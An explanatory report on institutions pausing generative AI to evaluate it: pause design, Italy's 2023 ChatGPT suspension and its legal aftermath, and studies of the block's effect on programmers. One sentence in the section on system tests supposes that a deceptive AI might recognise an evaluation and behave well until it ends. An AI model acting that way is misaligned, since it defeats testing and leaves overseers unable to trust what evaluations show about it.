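# What happened when institutions paused generative AI to evaluate it

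## What it means to pause generative AI for evaluation

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, usually made in everyday language. Developers make it by training a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights), on enormous collections of existing text or pictures until the model can continue or imitate them. A chatbot is a generative system that people use through conversation. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and a person who asks the same question twice can get different answers. People don't agree on exactly what counts as generative AI. When MaineIT, the information technology office of the US state of Maine, stopped state agencies from using generative AI in 2023, its directive covered music and voice simulation as well as ChatGPT, but exempted any chatbot the office had already approved.

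OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Until then, an institution that wanted new software mostly had to buy it, and could ask about accuracy and privacy before signing. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT without buying or installing anything, so by the time a school board or ministry first discussed it, some of its own people were probably using it. Schools faced this problem early. The chatbot could do many homework assignments, and children could take it up much faster than their teachers, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) pointed out in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. These institutions could no longer review the tool before anyone used it. They could either allow its use while they learned more about it or stop its use during that time.

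### Pauses, bans, recalls and late launches

A pause is a temporary stop to the use, release or training of an AI system, which the institution announces as temporary or as lasting until a review is done. Official names for it include moratorium, suspension, temporary limitation and delay. The word "pause" causes confusion because many people use it for a halt to the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, but also announced that Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These positions are consistent because one company's temporary stop, for a stated safety purpose, is a pause only in the narrower sense.

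A permanent ban differs from a pause because no finding is supposed to end it, so nobody has to plan an evaluation. But announcements don't reliably show how long a stop will last. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023, and by May their chancellor was ready to embrace it.

An institution that pauses an AI system to evaluate it typically has a suspicion, or one bad incident, and wants to know how large the problem is. In a recall, a maker or regulator takes back a product because somebody has already found the defect, then repairs it, replaces it or refunds the buyers. The two can overlap with AI, since a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone in minutes and restore it just as fast. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed framework for pulling back AI models after release, lists full removal from the market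 separately from a moratorium, under which a model stays off the market until an independent review approves its return. In its two examples of quick withdrawal, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to grow less willing to pull a model as more customers build it into their own products, and an institution whose staff have worked with a chatbot for a year faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

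Another limit of their framework is that it works only while the developer controls access. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own machines, and no later announcement affects those copies.

In a pause, an institution holds back something it could otherwise have gone ahead with, and gives a reason. A company that releases a product in June instead of March because the product was unfinished has not paused, however carefully it tested in between. From outside, a delay and a pause can look alike. A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. An outsider cannot rule that out without seeing the company's earlier schedule.

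### The parts of a pause

Doctors at a hypothetical hospital have begun using a public chatbot to draft discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home. In March, a pharmacist finds a letter that lists ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner and traces the error to the chatbot. The hospital blocks the chatbot for 90 days.

The pharmacist's discovery is the trigger, meaning the event or finding that led the institution to pause. The trigger influences what the institution examines. This hospital will look closely at doses, but may take much longer to notice that its doctors have been pasting patients' names into a company's website. A trigger does not have to be an accident. Anthropic said it delayed training because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety, not because of an incident.

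A pause's scope is the range of systems, people, devices and activities it covers. The hospital can block the chatbot on its own network and computers, but it has no control over its doctors' phones. It may also overlook the dictation program in radiology, which runs on a similar model under another name. Some use will therefore move elsewhere instead of stopping. The hospital could also have chosen a narrower scope, barring the chatbot only from writing about medicines. O'Brien and colleagues describe other partial measures, such as excluding certain users, capping the number of requests or switching off single features. Real pauses are often partial in ways that are not clear from the headlines. When South Korea's privacy regulator stopped downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek, the website kept working, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads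 Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

Evaluation means any organised attempt during the pause to find out something about the system or its effects. This definition is deliberately broad, but a pause can still involve no evaluation, as when a hospital appoints a committee that never meets.

The exit condition is whatever had to be true for the pause to end. If the hospital announces only that the pause will last 90 days, the exit condition is the passage of 90 days, and the chatbot comes back on day 91 regardless of what anyone has found. The hospital could instead require that fewer than one letter in a hundred contain a serious error and that the chatbot's provider sign a contract on patient data. The pause would then end when both requirements were met, which could be on day 20 or never.

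Institutions have tied their pauses to a date, a condition, or both. Maine's directive set a review after six months. South Korea's pause on DeepSeek was to last until the provider complied with the country's data protection rules. Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, used both a date and a condition in 2023. In its *ChatGPT* notice, it promised to suspend its restriction if OpenAI adopted a set of measures by 30 April.

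An exit condition may also become clear only after the pause ends. If the provider signs the contract on day 70 and the hospital lifts the block that afternoon, while the pharmacists are still halfway through checking doses, then the actual exit condition was the signed contract, whatever the hospital had announced.

A follow-up duty is an obligation that continues after the pause ends, such as a report, a deadline or monitoring. In the hospital, a pharmacist might check 50 letters a month and report to the board after half a year. Such a duty matters more for chatbots than for most equipment because the provider can change the model at any time. A hospital that approved a chatbot in May may be using a different model by September. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a series of small updates may bring new risks if nobody assesses each one before its release.

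### Four kinds of evaluation

Because the hospital is worried about doses, it needs a system test, which measures what the AI system does rather than relying on its maker's documents or promises. The pharmacists could remove the names from 200 old cases, have the chatbot draft a letter for each, and compare every dose with the correct one. They can draw on the letters the hospital kept from the winter, when doctors were using the chatbot, a record that a developer testing a model before release doesn't have.

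Finding no serious errors in 200 letters would prove less than it seems to. If a chatbot makes a serious error in one letter in a hundred, which is too often for the hospital's threshold, and the errors fall independently, it has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting through 200 letters without one. The pharmacists would need 299 clean letters to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even this longer test would usually miss rarer errors. A chatbot that makes a serious error once in 10,000 letters would pass it about 97 per cent of the time, and a hospital that sends 40,000 letters a year would still send roughly four dangerous ones.

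More letters would help with that, but not with risks the test doesn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues, writing about tests before release, note that some failures appear only when a model interacts with other software or with users who are trying to break it, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Such deception is of little concern in the hospital's drafting tool, but it is a serious problem for developers of the strongest models.

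A compliance check is an evaluation of whether listed legal or procedural requirements have been met. The hospital's lawyer would go through the privacy law and the provider's terms line by line to find out whether the provider keeps what doctors type, in which country, and whether it may train on the text. Testing the chatbot's letters would not answer those questions, and the lawyer can often settle them in a week. The weakness is that much of the evidence is the provider's own account of itself. Also, if the list has no requirement about doses, a provider can meet every item on it and still sell a chatbot that gets doses wrong.

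Both leave out the people who use the chatbot. The hospital needs a study of effects on users to find out whether doctors read a letter less carefully when a machine has drafted it, and whether they save any time. A complete block makes this difficult because it removes the use that the researchers want to observe. The hospital could compare the weeks before the block with the weeks after it. It could also keep the chatbot running on two wards and block it on two similar ones, which would give a cleaner comparison but would expose some patients to the risk that prompted the pause. In either design, doctors who secretly use chatbots on their phones would make the result less reliable. Ninety days is also too short to detect slow effects. If junior doctors who never write their own letters become worse at summarising a case, that might take years to show.

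Consultation is the simplest of the four, and institutions can easily mistake it for a formality. The hospital asks nurses, doctors and patients what they think. It might learn that nurses have been using the chatbot, without any manager knowing, to translate instructions for patients who speak no English, and that the block therefore has a drawback nobody had considered. Consultation cannot establish how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong, but it can help decide how many errors are tolerable, which the error rate alone does not determine. Somebody chose the threshold of one letter in a hundred, and the patients who carry the risk have a fair claim to a say in it.

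### What institutions have paused

The kind of evaluation that is possible depends on what has been paused. When the public loses access to a chatbot, a government authority has usually ordered the pause and the company has carried it out. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Italy's 2023 order formally limited the processing of personal data, and OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy. The authority can still examine the product because people elsewhere still use it. An employer or a school controls only its own accounts, devices and rules, but it knows its staff or students and can study them directly.

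Pauses by developers mostly concern frontier systems, meaning AI systems among the most capable at the time. A model can drop out of this group within months. O'Brien and colleagues define the term more narrowly, also requiring good reason to believe that the model could have dangerous capabilities. A developer that holds back the release of a finished model can test it for as long as it likes. A developer that pauses training has no new model to test, so it can only work on its computer security, its training methods, and its knowledge of earlier models. The press does not always distinguish between the two kinds of pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presented Anthropic's six-week pause as a delay to a model's release, while the essay tied it to pretraining, the first stage of training.

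The main cases fall out as follows.

- Access for the public: Italy restricted ChatGPT from 30 March 2023, the date given in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), to 28 April. South Korea's stop on DeepSeek downloads began on 15 February 2025 and ended on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Three countries acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026: Indonesia on the 10th, as Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, reported, Malaysia on the 11th and the Philippines on the 15th. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported Indonesia's decision to do so on 1 February, although ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had already counted Indonesia among the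 three a week earlier.
- Use by staff or pupils: Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City's in January 2023, and both districts had changed course by August 2023. Maine's executive agencies stopped in June 2023, for six months that became nine. The US Space Force followed with a memo of 29 September 2023, which Stars and Stripes (2023) described. On 2 September 2026 the two school districts announced new stops for the 2026–27 school year. The one in Los Angeles applies to all students, and New York's one-year moratorium, as Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, reported, to elementary and middle schools.
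- Release of a new model: Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one such model.
- Training: Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and may extend the delay. An open letter had asked all developers for a six-month pause in training their strongest systems in March 2023.

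## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and its aftermath

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have shown them the names, email addresses and partial credit card details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source code library and fixed it the same day. The leak lasted nine hours and affected 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active in that time, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision with which Italy's data protection authority closed its inquiry 19 months later. Up to 440 of those affected were in Italy.

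OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March and told the affected users a day later. It did not tell the Italian authority, which learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for four weeks. The legal dispute continued for another three years without settling whether OpenAI had a right to train its models on people's data.

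### The order of 30 March

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Before an organisation collects, stores or uses such data, it must settle on a legal basis, which is one of six reasons the regulation accepts. Three of them matter here. A company can rely on a contract if it needs the data to supply what a customer signed up for, or on consent if the person has freely agreed to that particular use. It can also rely on legitimate interest, its own or somebody else's, if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. People have a right to object when a company uses their data on this basis.

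A contract with the account holder is a plausible legal basis for running the chatbot, but training the model is harder to justify. OpenAI told the authority that more than 99 per cent of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Many people named on those pages have no contract with OpenAI, and nobody asked for their consent.

The authority gave four grounds for its order. OpenAI had not properly informed users or others whose data it had collected. It had no legal basis for using personal data in training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

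The GDPR lets a national authority limit data processing temporarily or permanently, up to a complete ban. Pasquale Stanzione, the Italian authority's president, imposed a temporary limitation and signed the order alone. He used an emergency rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting of the four-member board. The board had to ratify the order within 30 days or it would lapse, and it did so on 8 April. Critics noted that the order did not explain why the matter could not wait for a meeting.

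Limiting data processing effectively stopped ChatGPT in Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (VareseNews, 2023) reproduced the authority's press statement, which announced a stop to ChatGPT until it complied with privacy law. But blocking Italian users dealt with only part of the problem the authority had described, because the dentist's data stayed in the model and somebody in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about her.

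The order came about a week after the open letter asking for a six-month training pause, and some people connected the two. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, wrote that Stanzione had in effect granted the moratorium that Elon Musk and others wanted. The comparison is loose because the letter addressed all developers and concerned the dangers of future systems, while the order applied existing law to one company's product and left OpenAI free to train any system outside the reach of Italian data protection law.

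### Seven conditions for reopening

OpenAI and the authority quickly agreed on terms. OpenAI offered a meeting by email on 3 April, and two days later its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order. At a hearing a year later, OpenAI said the authority's second order had followed from a letter of commitments the company had sent. So at least some of the second order's conditions were things the company had already offered to do.

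That second order, of 11 April, listed nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the limitation suspended. It reported on all seven in a letter of 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

| Condition due by 30 April | What OpenAI reported on 28 April |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used their data for training, and what rights they had | It had published a policy on training in the privacy and help sections of its website |
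| 2. Give users and non-users a tool to object to training on data that OpenAI had obtained from third parties | It had set up an online form for objections and deletion requests from European users, besides an email address |
| 3. Give people a tool to have false personal data in ChatGPT's answers corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted | It was still studying how to make corrections, and meanwhile accepted requests by email or through the same form |
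| 4. Show the notice to new users before they registered, and to existing users when they first came back | It had put links on its home, login and registration pages, and existing users would see a window with the links |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | It had chosen legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations | It had provided an opt-out form |
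| 7. Ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age, and turn away minors | It asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. Existing users had to make a similar declaration |

By April the authority had shifted its focus from the bug that set off the inquiry to how OpenAI handled personal data in general. None of its nine conditions concerned the bug, which OpenAI had fixed before the authority acted.

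ChatGPT's reopening in Italy rested on a light compliance check. Under the order of 11 April, Garante privacy suspended the limitation from the day OpenAI met the seven conditions, asked the company to report what it had done, and kept the right to step in again if the measures proved inadequate. The order did not require an inspection first. Anyone could confirm some of the changes, such as a notice or a form, by opening the website, but that would not show whether ChatGPT stopped mentioning people who filled in the form. The authority's final decision, published with parts redacted, describes letters, documents and a hearing, but no test in which its staff put questions to ChatGPT and counted the false answers.

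The authority accepted less than it had seemed to ask for on two of the conditions. It had publicly described the age gate as requiring users to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI also admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, and an 11-year-old could get in by entering an earlier year of birth. The authority still counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the company's fine in 2024.

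The authority's order also required OpenAI to let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted where correction was impossible. Correction is difficult because a language model has no list of facts that someone could edit. OpenAI described the model to the authority as strings of numbers that tend to attach the most probable next word to the words before it. If ChatGPT gives a man a criminal record he doesn't have, the company can train the model further, which may remove the error, or filter his personal information out of the answers altogether. But false statements had been one of the four grounds for the suspension, and a request form helps only people who find out what ChatGPT says about them.

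### Two duties with later deadlines

The two remaining conditions fell due after ChatGPT was back. One required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the authority. The campaign was meant for people who might never visit OpenAI's website and so would miss the new notice and the form.

On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had complied. The newspaper *La Repubblica* had printed an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, in a business supplement. OpenAI had also bought advertising space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, written a web page and started work on a video that it hoped to publish jointly with the authority. It had not agreed any of this with the authority, which objected strongly three days later and demanded a new plan. OpenAI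 then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the authority replied that these plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended audience, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later attributed the dispute to a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time.

Age verification went better, though slowly. Under the order, OpenAI had to submit a plan by 31 May and have a working system by 30 September. At the end of May it sent five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and noted that European authorities had no common position on age verification. The authority replied that the choice was OpenAI's responsibility. On 29 September OpenAI named an outside firm, Yoti, to check the ages of users in Italy. OpenAI changed some of the methods after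 a short trial, and by November users could take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a tiny payment on a credit card in their own name. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed.

Scudiero had predicted on 1 April that age checks would need more artificial intelligence and more personal data, and they did. Users who had previously typed a date of birth now had to provide a selfie, a document or a card. The selfie method was also imprecise at the relevant ages. OpenAI gave its error as 1.79 years, more than the gap between a 12-year-old and the minimum age of 13. The authority sent questions in October and received the contract with Yoti, a risk assessment and a list of Yoti's certificates. Its decision gives no figures for how many children the system turned away, so it is hard to know whether the age checks, the most elaborate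 of the nine measures, worked.

### What the reopening left undecided

The Garante had suspended ChatGPT under an emergency power. On 12 April it said the urgency behind the order would end once OpenAI met the Garante's conditions. It restored ChatGPT on that basis, after people could read what OpenAI did with their data and object to it. The Garante had not found the service lawful, and its inquiry into possible breaches of the law would continue.

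The fifth condition required OpenAI to stop citing a contract as its legal basis for training on users' conversations and to choose either consent or legitimate interest. It chose legitimate interest, which, unlike consent, didn't require asking every user first. To decide whether that basis applied, someone had to weigh the company's purpose against the rights of the people whose data was used. The authority put that off by reserving the right to review the choice later.

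Other European authorities were asking similar questions by then. Orlando (2023) noted that on 13 April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT because of the Italian order. The task force's report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views and did not decide OpenAI's case. It reasoned that OpenAI trains its models to produce text that is not necessarily true, but that people are likely to take the answers as true. In its view, OpenAI therefore has to warn users clearly that answers may be inaccurate, and still has to keep personal data accurate. In December 2024 the board also adopted a general opinion on AI models and personal data, which did not decide OpenAI's case either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described this opinion as the first Europe-wide framework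 on the subject.

### The fine of November 2024

The Italian inquiry moved slowly. OpenAI answered the first set of questions in May 2023 and a second set in November. The authority sent its formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company in April and reached its decision on 2 November. On 20 December it announced that it had fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

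The authority found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis for training before ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. This was narrower than many reports suggested, because the authority did not find that legitimate interest was the wrong basis. OpenAI's lawyers had begun documenting a basis on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview without expecting a mass product, and that European law began to apply only once Europeans had discovered it and used it as a service. The authority rejected this argument, reasoning that a company that puts a free and easy tool online for the whole world is offering it to Europeans from the first day. In March 2023, about 1.8 million people in Italy were using ChatGPT each month.

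The authority also found that OpenAI had told people too little. Its privacy policy was available only in English and did not inform users or anyone else that OpenAI trained models on their data. This violation, together with the lack of a legal basis and age checks, accounted for 9 million euros of the fine. Another 320,000 euros was for failing to report the data breach to the Italian authority, the violation closest to the original trigger.

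The remaining 5.68 million euros, or 38 per cent of the total, was for OpenAI's handling of the information campaign, its only conduct after the pause began that drew a penalty. The authority justified the amount by noting that the campaign was one of the terms on which it had let ChatGPT return. If the authority had required the campaign before reopening, as it did with the first seven conditions, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to agree the content in advance. Once the service was running again, the authority could only complain, wait and eventually impose a fine.

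The authority did not rule on whether legitimate interest could justify the training or whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the law. It sent the file to Ireland for a decision on both questions. It wrote that the legal question about false statements, which it had raised in March 2023, was far from settled.

### The annulment of March 2026

Ireland became involved because of a GDPR rule known as the one-stop-shop. A company with no establishment in the EU has to deal with the data protection authority of every member state in which it operates. Once it has an establishment, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but the Irish authority recognised it as an establishment only from 15 February 2024. By then the Italian authority had sent its charges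 but not yet decided the case.

The Garante tried to keep jurisdiction over infringements that OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024, such as failing to report the breach. It argued that only continuing infringements, such as the false statements, passed to Ireland. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, asked in his subtitle whether the fine was the last episode of the saga, but OpenAI went to court. The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, cancelling both the fine and the six-month campaign (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

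The court published its reasons in May. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the one about jurisdiction alone. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explained that the court relied heavily on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. According to the opinion, when a company sets up its main establishment in the EU during a case, the case moves to the authority there. The Italian authority relied on a passage that linked such problems "mainly" to continuing infringements, but the court reasoned that "mainly" did not mean "only". The court also found the authority's argument logically flawed, because somebody has to examine an infringement to find out whether it is finished or continuing, and the question of who may examine it has to be settled first.

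Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The court therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the findings on training, information and age checks. Ireland would have to take them up, and as of March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. After the annulment, the Italian authority said it could not consider an appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. In mid-June, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the judgment had ended the Italian case "for now" and mentioned no appeal, and none has been reported since.

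For anyone designing a pause, the timing matters more than the point of law. The authority took a day to stop ChatGPT and four weeks to agree on its return, but it did not finish its evaluation in the ten and a half months before Ireland took over. If it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, it would have kept its jurisdiction. The annulment did not affect the 2023 orders, and a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures, for up to three months, against a company with its main establishment elsewhere in the EU. The Italian authority could probably pause a chatbot again, but another authority would have to make the final decision.

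### Whether the order was justified

A common criticism of the order was that the authority had acted alone and without consulting anyone, and the dates support this. Stanzione signed the order before the board had met. The authority sent OpenAI its first written questions on 4 April, five days after the order, asking how ChatGPT worked and what the company did to keep children out. The European task force was also formed after the order. No other EU authority followed Italy in stopping ChatGPT, and those that had opened cases on the same infringements later handed their files to Ireland.

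The Italian authority had no legal duty to wait for other data protection authorities, since OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU in March 2023, but it could easily have asked the company first. OpenAI offered a meeting within four days of the order and made its commitments within about a week, which suggests that a letter with a short deadline might have achieved much of the same. OpenAI might also have overlooked such a letter, because it had fewer than 400 employees and was receiving questions from many data protection authorities at once. The Italian authority, which had cut off OpenAI's users, was the one whose board met the company's top managers that week.

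Cross-Border Data Forum defended the suspension, arguing that pressure from the regulator made OpenAI publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduce age checks within weeks. This is broadly right but somewhat too generous. The age checks of April 2023 relied on whatever the user typed, and real verification arrived only in the autumn. Users had already been able to refuse training on their conversations by contacting OpenAI since the launch, and through an online form since February. The clearest gain was for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged at its hearing that it had offered them no way to object until the Italian authority stepped in. The company also accepted that the authority's demands had improved how its models handled personal data. It made the new objection form available across Europe, so people outside Italy benefited without losing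 access to ChatGPT.

Italian users lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in exchange for those gains, and economists have since tried to measure that loss. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to postpone training language models on the public posts of adults in Europe. Nobody lost a service during the talks, because Meta had not yet begun that training. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to strip out identifying details. ChatGPT, by contrast, already had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and the practices to which the Italian authority objected would have continued during any talks.

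### Replika and DeepSeek

The authority used the same power against two other chatbots, including Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. In February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, it ordered Replika's US developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children. It later suspended that order on conditions, as it did with ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros.

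The Italian authority issued its order against DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek's makers told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, which attributed DeepSeek's exclusion from the Italian market to its failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. In South Korea, where DeepSeek worked with the regulator, downloads resumed after about ten weeks.

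## Measured effects of the Italian suspension

OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks in April 2023, which gave economists an unusual chance to measure what people lose when they can't use a chatbot. Two teams studied programmers and a third studied the stock market. Their results conflict, and the most widely quoted figure, a 50 per cent fall in programmers' output, comes from a paper that its authors have since replaced.

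All three teams measured downsides of the pause, but none measured any harm it prevented. For example, they did not estimate how many children stayed off ChatGPT that month or how many Italians' conversations stayed out of OpenAI's training data. Their work helps to show how large the downsides of such a pause are, but not whether this one did more good than harm.

### Why a block in one country is useful to researchers

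The Italian suspension created a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who has access to something, much as random assignment would in a planned experiment. The Italian authority acted over privacy and gave no warning, and OpenAI cut off people in Italy however much they relied on ChatGPT, while people in France kept access. Researchers could therefore study ChatGPT's effect on programmers by comparing the two countries. Simply comparing users with non-users is less reliable because people choose whether to use ChatGPT, and keener programmers may adopt it sooner, so a difference in output might have nothing to do with the chatbot.

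Comparing Italy before and after the block would still mislead, because other things change from week to week. Economists therefore use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the block from the change in the place with it. The invented numbers below give the share of programmers who publish code on a given day.

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
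| Italy | 24% | 21% | −3 points |
| Comparison countries | 22% | 20% | −2 points |
| Estimated effect of the block | | | −1 point |

Italy's share fell by three percentage points, to 21 per cent. The share also fell by two points in countries that still had ChatGPT, perhaps because a holiday was approaching. Without the block, Italy's share would have been 22 per cent, so the block lowered it by one percentage point, or about 4.5 per cent.

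The method assumes that Italy would have followed the same path as the other countries without the suspension. Researchers can check whether the countries moved together in earlier weeks, but they cannot prove that they would have continued to. The estimate also averages over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them used it, a one-point fall overall would mean a four-point fall among users.

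### The 50 per cent figure

The first results came within three weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and it keeps a dated public record of their activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

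The output figure counts only releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for others to download. Most programmers rarely publish one. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4 per cent. About 960 of the Italian users were in this group, so the effect amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. The margin of error was wide, so the fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent.

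Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the same users' total activity or in two broader measures of their output. They also found nothing significant among users who listed no organisation. They suspected that programmers lost time looking for ways around the block before finding them.

In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used data on 36,358 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the block, 27 to 30 March, with the Monday to Thursday after it, 3 to 6 April. Releases became one part of a broader measure of whether a user had produced anything that day, such as a saved change to code. They also sorted users by experience instead of by organisation, treating anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced.

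In this larger sample, overall output did not fall. Experienced users produced about as much as before, although their routine work declined slightly. Their chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for an improvement) fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of about 2 per cent. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the block, and the effect then shrank.

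The 50 per cent figure should therefore no longer be quoted as the result. It described a rare event in about half of a small sample, and the same economists found no overall fall among four times as many people. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of chatbot use in Italy, still cites the 2023 paper for "a significant drop in coding productivity".

### Did beginners really do better without ChatGPT?

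To explain the rise among less experienced users, Kreitmeir and Raschky cited an experiment in which ChatGPT answered 517 programming questions and got 52 per cent of them wrong. People reading the answers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. A beginner who cannot recognise a wrong answer may lose more time to it than the right answers save. The economists also said that ChatGPT might simply have distracted these users.

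The finding is fragile. The study tested ten outcomes in four overlapping groups of users, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, neither the rise in less experienced users' output nor the fall in experienced users' closed issues was significant on the main measures. The most robust result was for quality, measured by how many of a user's proposed changes a project accepted. But most users have no proposal under review on most days, so this measure is nearly the same as whether a project accepted anything from them that day. The result may therefore reflect more accepted work rather than better work.

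Easter may also have affected the results, because the four days after the block fell in the week before it, when some people had already gone on holiday, and the Thursday is a public holiday in most of Spain. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this by repeating the analysis as if the block had happened just before Easter 2022, and they found no significant effect. For less experienced users, however, they still estimated a rise of 1.6 points in the share who produced something, close to the 1.9 points they estimated for the real block. The 2022 sample was smaller and its estimate less certain, so this doesn't prove that Easter caused the rise, but it doesn't rule it out either. Their results did hold when they dropped any one of the comparison countries, including Spain.

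A later study found the opposite. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. The study matched Italian users with similar users abroad and counted the projects users started and the changes they saved and proposed. Italians' output fell by 6.4 per cent during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 per cent. More experienced users showed no significant change.

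Bonabi and colleagues also looked at learning and cooperation. During the block, Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this was weaker. They reviewed and discussed each other's work about as much as before during the block, and 9.6 per cent more after ChatGPT came back. The researchers counted this increase as a benefit of ChatGPT, which is hard to accept because they compared it with the weeks before the block, when Italians also had ChatGPT.

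Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates undermine their own explanation for why the two teams disagreed about beginners. They argued that the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied were too few to see the effects on software projects, which take weeks. But the largest fall in output, 7.9 per cent, came in the block's first week, which included those four days. The fall was small and statistically insignificant in the second and third weeks, and larger again in the fourth.

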